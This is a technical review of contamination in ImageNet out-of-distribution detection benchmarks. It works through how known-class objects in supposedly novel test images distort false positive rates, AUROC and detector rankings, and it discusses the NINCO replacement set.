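Vaze and colleagues' main finding was that classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes are also better at recognising images from new classes. On the older, small benchmarks, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Across a range of ImageNet architectures, the correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it was almost perfect on both sets.

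Vaze and colleagues connect this to calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its chance of being right. More accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign of an unknown class.

They concluded that much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition could come from better ordinary training. They trained a plain classifier for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images, and used its highest logit as the score. On one standard benchmark, which uses 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution, this raised the baseline's AUROC from the published 0.577 to 0.830, above the best specialised method. On the ImageNet part of SSB, the highest logit of a ResNet-50 gave an AUROC of 0.787 on the easy set and 0.728 on the hard one. ARPL, a leading specialised method, scored only slightly higher, at 0.793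 and 0.740.

The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found probably holds even if about half of the OOD-labelled images contain known objects. Contamination should penalize better classifiers more, which would weaken the correlation, so it is unlikely to have created it. The true link may be stronger than the measured one. Both conclusions are inferences from how the scoring works.

The lower correlation on the more contaminated set fits this account. Vaze and colleagues instead attribute the looser relationship on ImageNet to the variety of architectures. That is plausible for ImageNet as a whole, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two sets, because the same architectures were tested on both. Still, the sets contain different classes, and their correlations could differ for many other reasons. The ViT, a clear exception to the trend on both sets, had also seen images of the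 supposedly unseen classes in an earlier stage of training.

Clean images give more direct evidence. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the false positive rate of the MSP score falls roughly linearly as accuracy rises, which supports Vaze and colleagues. But when they paired each classifier with its best detection method, the linear relationship disappeared, and the classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well. Accuracy therefore seems to help detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence much more than those that use its internal features.

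Galil and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detection, in a much larger collection of 525 classifiers. They tested on COOD, so their result needs the same caveat as the one from SSB. It extends the finding to more classifiers but doesn't test it on clean data.

### Keeping the images that fool a classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to be difficult because existing OOD images were so unlike ImageNet that some could be detected from local image statistics alone. They removed the ImageNet-1K images from the larger ImageNet collection and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept the images that the ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, then picked out 2,000 good-quality ones by hand. A typical image shows a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the known class "triceratops" but does not belong to it.

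A classifier might be confident about an image with an OOD label because it misclassified a new object as a known one, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues were looking for, or because it correctly recognised a known object. A filter based on confidence keeps both kinds of image, and it keeps the second kind more often.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 5% of a pool of 1,000 images contain a known object, and that the filter keeps 90% of these but only 20% of the clean images. It then keeps 45 of the 50 contaminated images and 190 of the 950 clean ones, so the contaminated share becomes

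$$\frac{45}{45 + 190} \approx 19\%.$$

The filter has nearly quadrupled the contaminated share without adding any contaminated images. A better classifier would raise the share further, because it would be confidently wrong about fewer of the clean images, so fewer of them would pass the filter. If only 5% of the clean images passed, about 48 would remain and the contaminated share would be 49%.

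The real pool probably started well above 5%. ImageNet-1K-OOD is a random selection of leftover classes, and 32.1% of its images are contaminated. With the invented pass rates of 90% and 20%, a pool like that would be 68% contaminated after filtering. ImageNet-O is 20.2% contaminated, the lowest rate of the six sets from ImageNet, so the manual selection must have removed much of the contamination that the filter had concentrated. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students make this selection over several months and memorise the classes beforehand, because they knew that many ImageNet pictures contain more than one class.

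ImageNet-O was also designed for a shorter list of known classes. Its original test uses 200 of the 1,000 classes as in-distribution, but the audit searched for all 1,000. Some of the contamination may therefore come from later researchers using the images with a longer list than intended.

Galil and colleagues have a different criticism of ImageNet-O, which is that it is unfair to ResNet-50 because its makers chose images that fool a ResNet-50. In their experiments, ResNet-50 scored lower on it than every other classifier. They therefore built a separate test for each classifier. For each novel class in COOD, they averaged the classifier's confidence over 150 images, and they sorted the classes by this average. They then took groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at eleven points along the sorted list, from the easiest to the hardest, and tested the classifier on 50 other images from each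 class.

This is fairer to the ResNet-50, but it brings back the concentration effect for whole classes. A class whose pictures are full of known objects will have a high average confidence and move towards the hard end of the list. Galil and colleagues report that every classifier falls to nearly chance performance at the highest level, which they interpret as extreme difficulty. But images of known classes would also give an AUROC of about 0.5, because a good detector would score them like any other ID image. The hardest level probably contains look-alikes, such as the viceroy, and known objects under other names, and the AUROC can't show the proportions.

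Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a test set that is both clean and challenging without checking the images by hand. An automatic filter would have to tell difficult new objects from known ones, which is the task the test set is meant to evaluate detectors on.

### The same problem in smaller images

Researchers had already met this problem on a smaller scale. In 2021, many papers used CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, as in-distribution data and Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution selection of 200 ImageNet classes, as OOD data. CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class, and Tiny ImageNet has six breeds of dog. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that a detector could get a perfect score only by accepting dogs from CIFAR-10 and rejecting dogs from Tiny ImageNet.

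They checked the OOD test sets in two steps, first marking whole classes that matched a CIFAR class and then looking for known objects in the images of other classes. The table shows how many images they reclassified as in-distribution in three of the sets. The two steps correspond to what Bitterwolf and colleagues later named categorical and incidental contamination.

| Supposed OOD set | Images | Known classes from CIFAR-10 | Known classes from CIFAR-100 |
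|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

The overlap between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet is 12%, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of around 15%. The most striking change is in LSUN, whose scenes contain almost nothing from CIFAR-10, while about a quarter of them contain something from CIFAR-100, which has classes for furniture and buildings. The same images can therefore be clean for one classifier and heavily contaminated for another. A longer list of known classes generally increases the contamination, so ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes, is especially difficult.

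Yang and colleagues moved the overlapping images to the in-distribution side instead of deleting them, so a detector now had to accept the ImageNet dogs. Scores that had looked almost perfect became much worse. The false positive rate of ODIN, a popular method that adjusts the softmax, rose from 0.46% to 55.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The rate for another method, MCD, rose from 0.01% to 68.6%.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the detectors had been responding to small differences between the two data sources rather than to what the pictures showed. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a detector separates CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet perfectly but can't tell a dog from anything else within Tiny ImageNet. The in-distribution set now includes 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet, and FPR@95 allows the detector to reject 560 of the set's 11,207 images. Even if all 560 come from Tiny ImageNet,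 it must accept the other 647 Tiny ImageNet images in the set, or 54%. Since it can't tell these from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it also accepts 54% of the images still labelled OOD, close to ODIN's 55.0%.

The imaginary detector would have an AUROC of about 0.95, but ODIN's was 0.888, so something else must also have made the revised test harder.

*OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of shared benchmarks for OOD detection, takes the simpler approach of deleting the overlapping Tiny ImageNet images: 1,207 for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100. After deletion, how a detector treats a Tiny ImageNet image of a dog no longer affects its score. But the detector can still score well by telling one data source from the other, the weakness that Yang and colleagues had exposed by moving the images instead.

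## Calculation: what contamination does to scores and rankings

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images labelled OOD, and 400 of them contain a known object. Detector X accepts 20% of the 600 clean images and 90% of the 400 contaminated ones, for a total of 120 + 360 = 480. All 480 count as errors, so X's measured false positive rate is 48%, although it accepts only 20% of the images that really are OOD.

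### The false positive rate

Let $p$ be the contaminated share of the test set, $F$ the share of clean images that the detector accepts, and $A$ the share of contaminated images that it accepts. The measured rate $M$ is the average of $F$ and $A$, weighted by how common each kind of image is:

$$M = (1-p)F + pA.$$

The tester sets the threshold from ID images alone, so contamination doesn't move it. Deleting the contaminated images would change $M$ but neither $F$ nor $A$. (Errors among the ID images can move the threshold, which the formula takes as given.)

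A detector that never accepts a clean image has $F = 0$. If it treats contaminated images like any other ID images, it accepts 95% of them, because the threshold lets through 95% of ID images. So $A = 0.95$, and its measured false positive rate is $0.95p$, or about 57% on Places, where the audit found $p = 0.595$. A detector whose score is unrelated to the image accepts 95% of all images, so its measured rate is 95%. Detectors between these two extremes therefore score between about 57% and 95% on Places.

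A detector can get below 57% on Places only by rejecting contaminated images more often than ordinary ID images, which means failing to recognize known objects. Rejecting one more percentage point of the contaminated images lowers $M$ by 0.595 points, compared with 0.405 for the clean images. Whenever more than half of a test set is contaminated, a researcher tuning a detector on it gains more from an extra point of wrong rejections than from an extra point of correct ones.

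### AUROC

For AUROC, take a random ID image and a random OOD-labelled image. With probability $1-p$ the OOD-labelled image is clean, and the ID image scores higher with probability $U$, the AUROC on clean images. With probability $p$ it is contaminated, and the ID image scores higher with some other probability $V$, counting ties as half. Together,

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-p)U + pV.$$

If the detector can't distinguish contaminated images from ordinary ID images, each is equally likely to score higher, and $V = 0.5$. For a detector with a clean AUROC of 0.95 on SSB-hard, where $p = 0.416$, this gives

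$$0.584 \times 0.95 + 0.416 \times 0.5 \approx 0.76.$$

Even with $U = 1$, the detector would score only $1 - p/2$, or 0.79. The table shows how a detector would score on four of the audited sets if it made no errors on clean images and treated the contaminated images as ordinary ID images.

| Test set | Contaminated share | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 0.70 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 0.79 |
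| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.98 |

These formulas are older than the audits. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derived them in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* for problems where researchers have some confirmed positive examples and a larger set that nobody has checked. In molecular biology, for instance, an experiment can show that a protein has a certain function, but a failed experiment doesn't show that the protein lacks it. ImageNet labels have a similar gap because they don't record everything in the picture. Researchers commonly count the unchecked examples as negatives, much as an OOD test counts all its borrowed images as OOD. Jain and colleagues proved that this understates the true AUROC whenever the measured value is above 0.5, provided the hidden positives are like the confirmed ones.

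### When the order of detectors survives

A score that is wrong by the same amount for everyone could still rank detectors correctly. If two detectors accept contaminated images equally often, the term $pA$ is the same for both and cancels:

$$M_Y - M_X = (1-p)(F_Y - F_X).$$

Contamination multiplies the gap by $1-p$ and leaves the order unchanged. On Places, a 10-point lead on clean images would shrink to about 4 points, which a tester could more easily mistake for chance.

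*AUCp* (Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this case in medical imaging. The aim was to pick the best of many saved versions of a network that detects disease in scans, without any labelled patients. The method counts every scan in an unlabelled set as diseased and computes AUROC against scans of people known to be healthy. In the paper's two Alzheimer's sets, 385 of the 653 scans came from healthy people, so the contaminated share was 59%, about the same as in Places. Across the saved versions of one network, the contaminated AUROC still correlated at about 0.96 with the true AUROC in both sets.

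The healthy scans on the two sides came from randomly dividing one group, so a network was unlikely to treat them differently. Siddiquee and colleagues require the hidden healthy scans to follow the same distribution as the known ones. Their results were less consistent on a set of brain-tumour scans, where the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across four methods even though the contaminated share was only 30%. The contaminated share alone therefore doesn't determine how well the ranking is preserved.

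*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) has a related result for training. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, training a model to maximise AUROC on the noisy labels also trains it to maximise AUROC on the clean ones, even if the number of wrong labels is unknown. This condition is doubtful for OOD test sets, because strong and weak classifiers may treat a half-hidden object very differently.

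### When the order reverses

Compare X with a worse detector, Y, which accepts 35% of the clean images but only 60% of the contaminated ones. Y makes more mistakes of both kinds, since it lets in more unknown objects and misses more known ones. At $p = 0.40$ the measured rates are

$$M_X = 0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 90\% = 48\%,$$
$$M_Y = 0.6 \times 35\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 45\%.$$

Y appears to be better by 3 points, although X is better by 15 points on clean images.

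To find when this happens in general, suppose X is better on clean images ($F_X < F_Y$) and accepts more of the contaminated ones ($A_X > A_Y$). X measures worse than Y when its extra acceptances of contaminated images outweigh its lead on clean ones:

$$p(A_X - A_Y) > (1-p)(F_Y - F_X).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{F_Y - F_X}{(F_Y - F_X) + (A_X - A_Y)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30)$, or one third.

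| Contaminated share | X measures | Y measures | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 35% | X |
| 20% | 34% | 40% | X |
| 33.3% | 43% | 43% | Tie |
| 40% | 48% | 45% | Y |
| 59.5% | 62% | 50% | Y |

Five of the audited sets have a contaminated share above one third: Places, Species, both halves of SSB, and COOD. If the two detectors kept the same $F$ and $A$ everywhere, Y would rank above X on these five sets and below it on all the others. A researcher who saw this split might well conclude that each detector suits a different kind of image.

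AUROC rankings can reverse in the same way. Suppose X has $U = 0.90$ and $V = 0.50$, while Y has $U = 0.85$ and $V = 0.70$ because it gives many contaminated images low scores. At $p = 0.40$, X has a measured AUROC of 0.74 and Y has 0.79. Y overtakes X when $p$ exceeds 0.20, so a test set as contaminated as ImageNet-O would put Y slightly ahead.

Since $A_X - A_Y$ can't exceed 1, the condition also implies that contamination can't overturn a lead in FPR@95 larger than $p/(1-p)$. This limit is about 5 percentage points for OpenImage-O and under 3 for the iNaturalist plants. For SSB-hard it is 71 points, and almost no lead is that large. These limits are worst cases, reached only if one detector accepts every contaminated image and the other rejects them all.

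Contamination can also exaggerate a lead. If the better detector accepts 20% of clean images and 60% of contaminated ones, and the worse detector accepts 30% and 90%, their measured rates at $p = 0.40$ are 36% and 54%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 18. This could easily happen when one detector gives high scores to nearly everything. Whether contamination shrinks, exaggerates or reverses a gap therefore depends on how $A$ varies with $F$ among real detectors, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

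In ordinary image classification, wrong labels can also change rankings once there are enough of them, although there they favour the stronger models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that larger networks reproduce the wrong labels in a test set more often than smaller ones do. On ImageNet, correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models at the actual error rate of about 6%. But when Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of mislabelled images by a further 6%, the small ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. In most OOD test sets, the share of contaminated images is well above either level.

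### Why the contaminated share is not enough to correct a score

Since the audit provides $p$ for each test set, it is tempting to correct published scores by solving the formula for $F$:

$$F = \frac{M - pA}{1-p}.$$

But a paper that reports $M$ doesn't report $A$, so $F$ remains uncertain even if $p$ is known exactly. Suppose a detector's $M$ on SSB-hard is 45%. Its $F$ is then about 6% if it accepts every contaminated image and about 77% if it rejects them all.

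Jain and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the hidden positives are like the confirmed ones. For an OOD test this means $A = 0.95$, which would put $F$ at about 9% in the same example. They tested their corrections on twelve real datasets and found them effective, but they had chosen at random which positives to hide, so the assumption was true by construction. The contaminated images in an OOD test set are the ones that got past a comparison of class names, and in some sets a further filter, so they are not a random sample of the ID images.

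Existing results suggest that the assumption of $V = 0.5$ fails for at least one set, SSB-easy, where $p$ is 0.534. Under that assumption, no detector could score above 0.733 on SSB-easy, but Vaze and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.787 for a ResNet-50. The correction would give the ResNet-50 a clean AUROC of 1.12, which is impossible. The measured value requires $V$ to be at least 0.60, so the network must tend to score contaminated images lower than ordinary ID images. The assumption could hold only if less than 43% of SSB-easy were contaminated, about 10 points below the share the audit found.

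Even a mild departure from the assumption can matter. One reason is that $A$ combines two rates. If $c$ is the share of contaminated images that are categorical, then

$$A = cA_{\text{cat}} + (1-c)A_{\text{inc}}.$$

A hayfield looks much like the training images for "hay", so most classifiers should accept it, and $A_{\text{cat}}$ is probably close to 95%. A classifier will accept an image because of a few oranges behind a bat only if it detects the oranges, so $A_{\text{inc}}$ probably varies much more. Suppose half of the contamination in SSB-hard is categorical and every detector accepts 95% of it. A detector that accepts 40% of the incidental cases then has $A = 67.5\%$, and one that accepts 80% has $A = 87.5\%$. If both have a measured rate of 45%, their clean rates are 29% and 15%. The audit doesn't report $c$, and the right value would differ between test sets.

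The choice of score also affects $A$, even with the same classifier. The Species results of Bitterwolf and colleagues imply that one ViT accepts about 85% of the contaminated images with MSP but about 75% with the Mahalanobis score.

Correcting every score with the same assumed $A$ also can't repair a ranking. The correction subtracts one constant from every measured rate and divides the result by another, so the order doesn't change. With $A = 0.95$ and $p = 0.40$, detectors X and Y would get corrected rates of 17% and 12%. Y would still appear better, and its corrected rate would be much further from its true 35% than the uncorrected 45% was.

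A proper correction needs a separate $A$ for each detector. Measuring it requires identifying the contaminated images and running the detector on them, but anyone who has identified those images can delete them and measure $F$ directly.

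## Scoring the same detectors before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues had sorted about 400 images from each test set by eye, so they could run detectors on a whole sample and then on its clean images alone, using 26 classifiers with eleven scores each. Between the two runs, they removed only the contaminated and unclear images and kept the detector, its threshold and the source of the images the same. The comparison therefore shows how often real detectors accept contaminated images, which the formulas for the measured rate do not give.

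Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 clean images and recommend that anyone who tests on an original set also report results on its cleaned subset. Going by the published percentages, Places has only 153 clean images and Species 172, compared with 383 for the iNaturalist plants. A false positive rate of 40% measured on 153 images has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### One transformer on Species and Places

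The paper's main example is a Vision Transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives its false positive rates with the softmax baseline (MSP) and the Mahalanobis score. The last column, calculated from the two rates before it, is the share of the removed images that the detector accepted.

| Test set | Score | Whole sample | Clean images | Fall | Removed images |
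|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | MSP | 66.3% | 40.7% | 25.6 points | 86% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% | 33.2 points | 75% |
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 19.6 points | 71% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 26.3 points | 74% |

On Species, the Mahalanobis score accepted 198 of the 400 images, and 170 of those contained a known object. More than 85% of its recorded false positives were therefore not errors, and its real error rate was about a third of the measured rate.

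Cleaning also widened the gap between the two scores. They were 1.2 points apart on the whole Places sample, but Mahalanobis led by 7.9 points on the clean images. On Species, its lead grew from 16.8 points to 24.4.

Mahalanobis fell further than MSP mainly because it accepted so few of the clean images. The fall is $r(A-F)$, where $r$ is the share of the sample that the auditors removed, $A$ is the acceptance rate on those images and $F$ is the rate on the clean ones. As the last column shows, Mahalanobis had a lower $A$ than MSP on Species and only a slightly higher one on Places, so its larger falls aren't evidence that it recognised more known objects.

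Results changed little on sets with little contamination. With MSP, the same ViT went from 15.2% to 14.1% on the plants and from 35.2% to 36.1% on OpenImage-O. The figure for OpenImage-O rose because the ViT had accepted only 8 of the 32 images that the auditors removed, a smaller share than of the clean images. The set's labellers had overlooked the known objects in these images, and the ViT apparently failed to recognise many of them too.

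### How often the order changes

Eleven scores give 55 pairs to compare on each test set. For this ViT, cleaning reversed the order of four pairs on Places and three on Species, and turned two more on Places into ties. The other 101 of the 110 comparisons did not change. In all seven reversals, the two scores differed by at most four clean images, so the reversals could easily be due to chance.

One of the seven involves relative Mahalanobis, a variant that takes an image's distance to the nearest class mean and subtracts its distance to the mean of all training images. It looked slightly worse than MSP on the whole Places sample (60.2% against 59.5%) but was slightly better on the clean images (37.9% against 39.9%).

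The order stays largely the same, mainly because a score that accepts more clean images also tends to accept more contaminated ones. On Species, Mahalanobis accepted the smallest share of both, 16% of the clean images and 75% of the removed ones. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to similar training images, accepted the largest share of both, 66% and 97%. Contamination narrows the differences between these scores much more than it changes their order.

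There are larger reversals with other classifiers. Take an EfficientNet-B7 trained by "noisy student", a method that adds a huge collection of images without ImageNet labels. Two of the scores that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried on it are:

- **Energy**, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, $\log \sum_c e^{o_c}$.
- **Cosine**, the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and the mean features of any known class.

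| EfficientNet-B7 on Places | Energy | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Clean images | 39.9% | 31.4% |
| Removed images | 60% | 73% |

Energy appears almost 5 points better than cosine on the uncleaned Places sample, but it accepts more of the images that really are OOD and fewer of the removed images, most of which aren't. At these acceptance rates, Energy scores better than cosine once the removed images exceed about 40% of the sample, and they made up 62% of the Places sample. Averaged over all eleven cleaned subsets, cosine also had the lower false positive rate with this classifier, at 47.0% compared with 62.5% for Energy.

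Contamination can also hide a difference between two classifiers. With MSP, an EfficientNet-B7 and a DeiT III transformer, both trained only on ImageNet-1K, performed about equally well on the whole Places sample, with rates of 66.7% and 65.2%. On the clean images, their rates were 59.5% and 47.7%. The gap was therefore 1.5 points on the original set and about 12 on the clean images, though the latter estimate has a wide margin of error.

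### Whether the flying fox is typical

In the flying fox example, the evaluation penalises the ViT for recognising the oranges in the background and rewards the ResNet-50 for missing them. If most contaminated images were like this, the weaker classifier would reject more of them than the stronger one.

The appendix results allow this check, but some columns need careful reading. For ImageNet-1K-OOD, the 360 open-set classes and both halves of SSB, the columns that supposedly cover the full samples seem to cover only the removed images. For example, no whole number of images out of 400 gives the 77.6% rate reported for SSB-hard, but 149 of the 192 images the auditors removed does. If so, these columns give $A$ directly, though the removed images include unclear ones as well as contaminated ones. The table compares the ViT from the Species example with a ResNet-50, both using MSP.

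| Test set | ViT, clean images | ResNet-50, clean images | ViT, removed images | ResNet-50, removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 39.9% | 58.2% | 71% | 82% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 65.5% | 83.0% | 90% | 93% |
| 360 open-set classes | 39.4% | 67.4% | 69% | 83% |

The ResNet-50 accepted more of the removed images in all three sets and in both halves of SSB. The flying fox is therefore a real case but not a typical one, at least for this pair and this score. The ResNet-50 has a high acceptance rate overall. It accepted 58% of the Places images in which the auditors found no known-class object, so many of its "correct" acceptances of contaminated images were probably high-confidence predictions of some other class.

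The effect in the example still appears slightly. The ViT's acceptance rate was 24 to 32 points higher on the removed images than on the clean ones, while the ResNet-50's was only 10 to 24 points higher. A known object makes more difference to the better classifier, as it should. This counts against the ViT on the original test sets, but doesn't put the ResNet-50 ahead. On Places, the ViT's lead shrinks from 18 points on the clean images to about 14 on the whole sample.

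Old scores also can't be corrected by setting $A$ at 95%, or at any other single value, for every detector. Across the sets above, the rate for the ViT with MSP alone ranged from 25% on the images removed from OpenImage-O to 90% on those removed from ImageNet-1K-OOD.

### Why the new rankings on NINCO don't isolate contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared average rankings on the older, contaminated sets with rankings on NINCO. With a higher-resolution version of the ViT, Mahalanobis replaced ViM as the best detector on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. Among classifiers using MSP, transformers pretrained with CLIP, which matches images with captions, led on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, beat them on NINCO.

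Removing contamination may not account for all of this, because NINCO also has different novel classes, and a detector may be good at rejecting cacti but bad at rejecting spiders. The cleaned subsets help separate the two effects, since they keep the old sources but leave out the known-class objects.

| | Older sets | Cleaned subsets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score with the ViT | ViM | ViM and Mahalanobis, tied at 22.4% | Mahalanobis, 27.5% |
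| Place of relative Mahalanobis | 6th | 3rd, 25.5% | 2nd, 31.2% |
| Best classifier with MSP | CLIP transformer | CLIP transformer, 37.3% | ConvNeXt, 47.2% |

Cleaning may explain ViM's loss of its sole lead and much of relative Mahalanobis's rise, although relative Mahalanobis took third place on the cleaned subsets by only 0.2 points over Energy. The best classifier changed only with the new classes, and the margins were slim. The ConvNeXt trailed the best CLIP transformer by 1.3 points on the cleaned subsets and led the nearest one by 1.6 points on NINCO.

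Some of the change in the first step, from the older sets to the cleaned subsets, may be an artefact of averaging. If the averages for the older sets include the four columns that cover only removed images, they give contaminated images far too much weight.

New classes can change which score does best even when neither test set is contaminated. The averages on the cleaned subsets and on NINCO cover the same 26 classifiers and eleven scores, but for ten of the classifiers, the best score differs between the two. For example, the noisy-student EfficientNet does best with the similarity scores on the cleaned subsets and with the plain highest logit on NINCO. Many of the other changes are between scores less than a point apart. A different best score on NINCO is therefore weak evidence that the earlier result was due to contamination.

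NINCO's average weights its 64 classes equally, while the other average weights its eleven sources equally, so the 153 images from Places together count as much as the 383 plant images.

### How EVA02-L scored on the old sets in 2026

More recently, Rozumnyi and colleagues used the original sets to test EVA02-L, a large transformer that classifies 91.5% of the reannotated ImageNet validation images correctly. They combined it with 21 detectors and reported the lowest false positive rate on each test set.

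If $p$ is the contaminated share and $M$ the measured rate, the detector can have accepted at most $M/p$ of the contaminated images, because even a detector that made no errors on clean images would need that many acceptances to reach $M$. On Places this gives

$$A \leq \frac{0.253}{0.595} \approx 43\%.$$

The last column of the table applies the same limit to the other sets, using the contaminated shares from the 2023 audit.

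| Test set | Best detector | FPR@95 | Contaminated share | Highest possible $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 open-set classes | Energy with ReAct | 11.9% | 26.9% | 44% |
| COOD | Mahalanobis++ | 13.8% | 38.2% | 36% |
| Places | NNGuide | 25.3% | 59.5% | 43% |
| SSB-easy | NECO | 30.0% | 53.4% | 56% |
| SSB-hard | ViM | 33.1% | 41.6% | 80% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 40.2% | 57.0% | 71% |

ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing Energy, and Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances. NNGuide combines logits with the features of nearby training images, and NECO uses the geometry of the features.

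A detector that treated contaminated images like ordinary ID images would score about 57% on Places. The winner scores 25.3%, less than half of that, which is possible only if it rejects at least 57% of the contaminated images. The audit's sampling error doesn't change this much. If the contaminated share were 55% instead of 59.5%, the upper limit on $A$ would be 46%.

The limit is also generous because it assumes no errors on clean images. On the pooled set of 2,715 cleaned images, the best detector for EVA02-L had a false positive rate of 12.2%. If the best detector on Places had the same rate on the clean images there, it accepted only about 34% of the contaminated ones.

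That 12.2% doesn't show how cleaning would change the score on Places. In the pool, 751 of the images come from the plants and OpenImage-O, which were easy for EVA02-L even before cleaning, and only 325 come from Places and Species. The best detector is also different, Mahalanobis++ instead of NNGuide.

One of the most accurate classifiers rejects many pictures with known objects in them, possibly because some of the objects, such as a pole beside a road or a strip of shore behind the sea, are too small or too unlike the training pictures to produce a high score. A better classifier doesn't necessarily accept more of these pictures. If it gives ordinary ImageNet photographs higher scores, the threshold that accepts 95% of them can rise, and an image with a half-hidden object may fall below it even when the classifier names the object correctly. Rozumnyi and colleagues also left doubtful images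 out of their ID set, which probably raised the threshold a little further.

The other possibility is a selection effect. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the detector with the lowest rate on each set, and on a set like Places the easiest way to get a low rate is to reject contaminated images. With 21 candidates, there is a fair chance that at least one rejects unusually many of them, whether or not it is good at rejecting novel classes.

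The 2023 results suggest that both contribute. On Places, the eleven scores for the ViT accepted between 61% and 81% of the removed images. Selection can't explain why even the most permissive score rejected almost a fifth of them. But ViM, the score that looked best on the whole sample, also accepted the fewest removed images. Choosing it was harmless here, since it was within one image of the best score on the clean part. With the noisy-student EfficientNet, choosing Energy over cosine because it looked better on the whole sample would have made the result 8.5 points worse.

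Whichever explanation is right, the results on Places overstate progress, because part of the improvement comes from rejecting images that contain known objects. The best rate fell 23 points, from 48.4% for the ViT in the 2023 comparison to 25.3% for EVA02-L. The share of contaminated images that the best detector accepted also fell, from roughly 61% to at most 43%. These images make up about 60% of the set, so rejecting more of them accounts for at least 11 of the 23 points, or about half of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the earlier rate comes from a sample, and the images removed from it include some unclear ones.

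Scoring all 21 detectors separately on the contaminated and clean images would show which explanation matters more. If nearly all of them reject most of the contaminated Places images, the objects are too faint for EVA02-L at that threshold. If NNGuide stands out from the rest, the selection matters more.

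## NINCO: a replacement checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to accompany their audit. The test set contains no known objects, so a detector cannot lower its false positive rate by overlooking them. It has 5,879 images in 64 novel classes, about 92 per class, and is much smaller than either half of SSB.

### Choosing classes and checking images

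The authors started with candidate classes, such as an animal species or a dish, from existing image collections. To remove categorical contamination, they compared the meaning of each candidate with the known classes, using dictionary definitions and, for living things, biological taxonomy.

They looked at every image in the classes that passed, with a ViT's five most probable known classes displayed beside it. They deleted an image if it showed a known object anywhere, if they were unsure about an object, or if the novel object was missing. For example, a photograph of donuts next to a coffee mug must be deleted because "coffee mug" is a known class. A photograph of a closed donut box must be deleted even if nothing in it is known, since it can't test how a detector responds to donuts.

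The ViT's guesses only served as reminders for the person who decided on each image, so they could not raise the share of contaminated images as ImageNet-O's confidence filter had. But deleting doubtful images probably removed some of the hardest OOD images from NINCO, because an image that puzzles a careful person may well be difficult for a detector too.

Species supplied 35 of the 64 classes, although more than half of its images are contaminated. Bitterwolf and colleagues list six other sources: Places, the iNaturalist plants, the iNaturalist project itself, Food-101 (photographs of dishes), Caltech-101 (an older collection of object pictures) and MYNursingHome (indoor objects in nursing homes).

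### Why the average is over classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a false positive rate for each novel class and report the mean of the 64 rates, along with their spread. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images and the detector accepts a share $F_k$ of them, the mean over classes and the rate over all images pooled together are

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64} F_k, \qquad F_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k F_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

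The mean over classes and the pooled rate can differ a lot. Suppose a detector accepts 10% of 200 spider images and 90% of 50 seal images. The mean over the two classes is 50%, but the pooled rate is 65 out of 250, or 26%. Pooling gives the spiders four times the weight of the seals merely because more spider photographs were available and passed the check.

*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, from the software library pytorch-ood, warns that metrics computed over the entire dataset will differ slightly from the published ones for this reason. The library also labels every NINCO image −1 by default, so a user who wants the mean over classes has to recover the classes from the folder names.

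Rozumnyi and colleagues pool the images, so their false positive rate of 16.9% for EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ is not directly comparable with the 2023 results.

The spread matters because two detectors with the same mean can fail in different ways. One might accept a quarter of the images in every class, while another rejects every image in 48 classes and accepts every image in the other 16. Both average 25%, but the second would be the worse choice for a user who expects to encounter one of those 16 classes.

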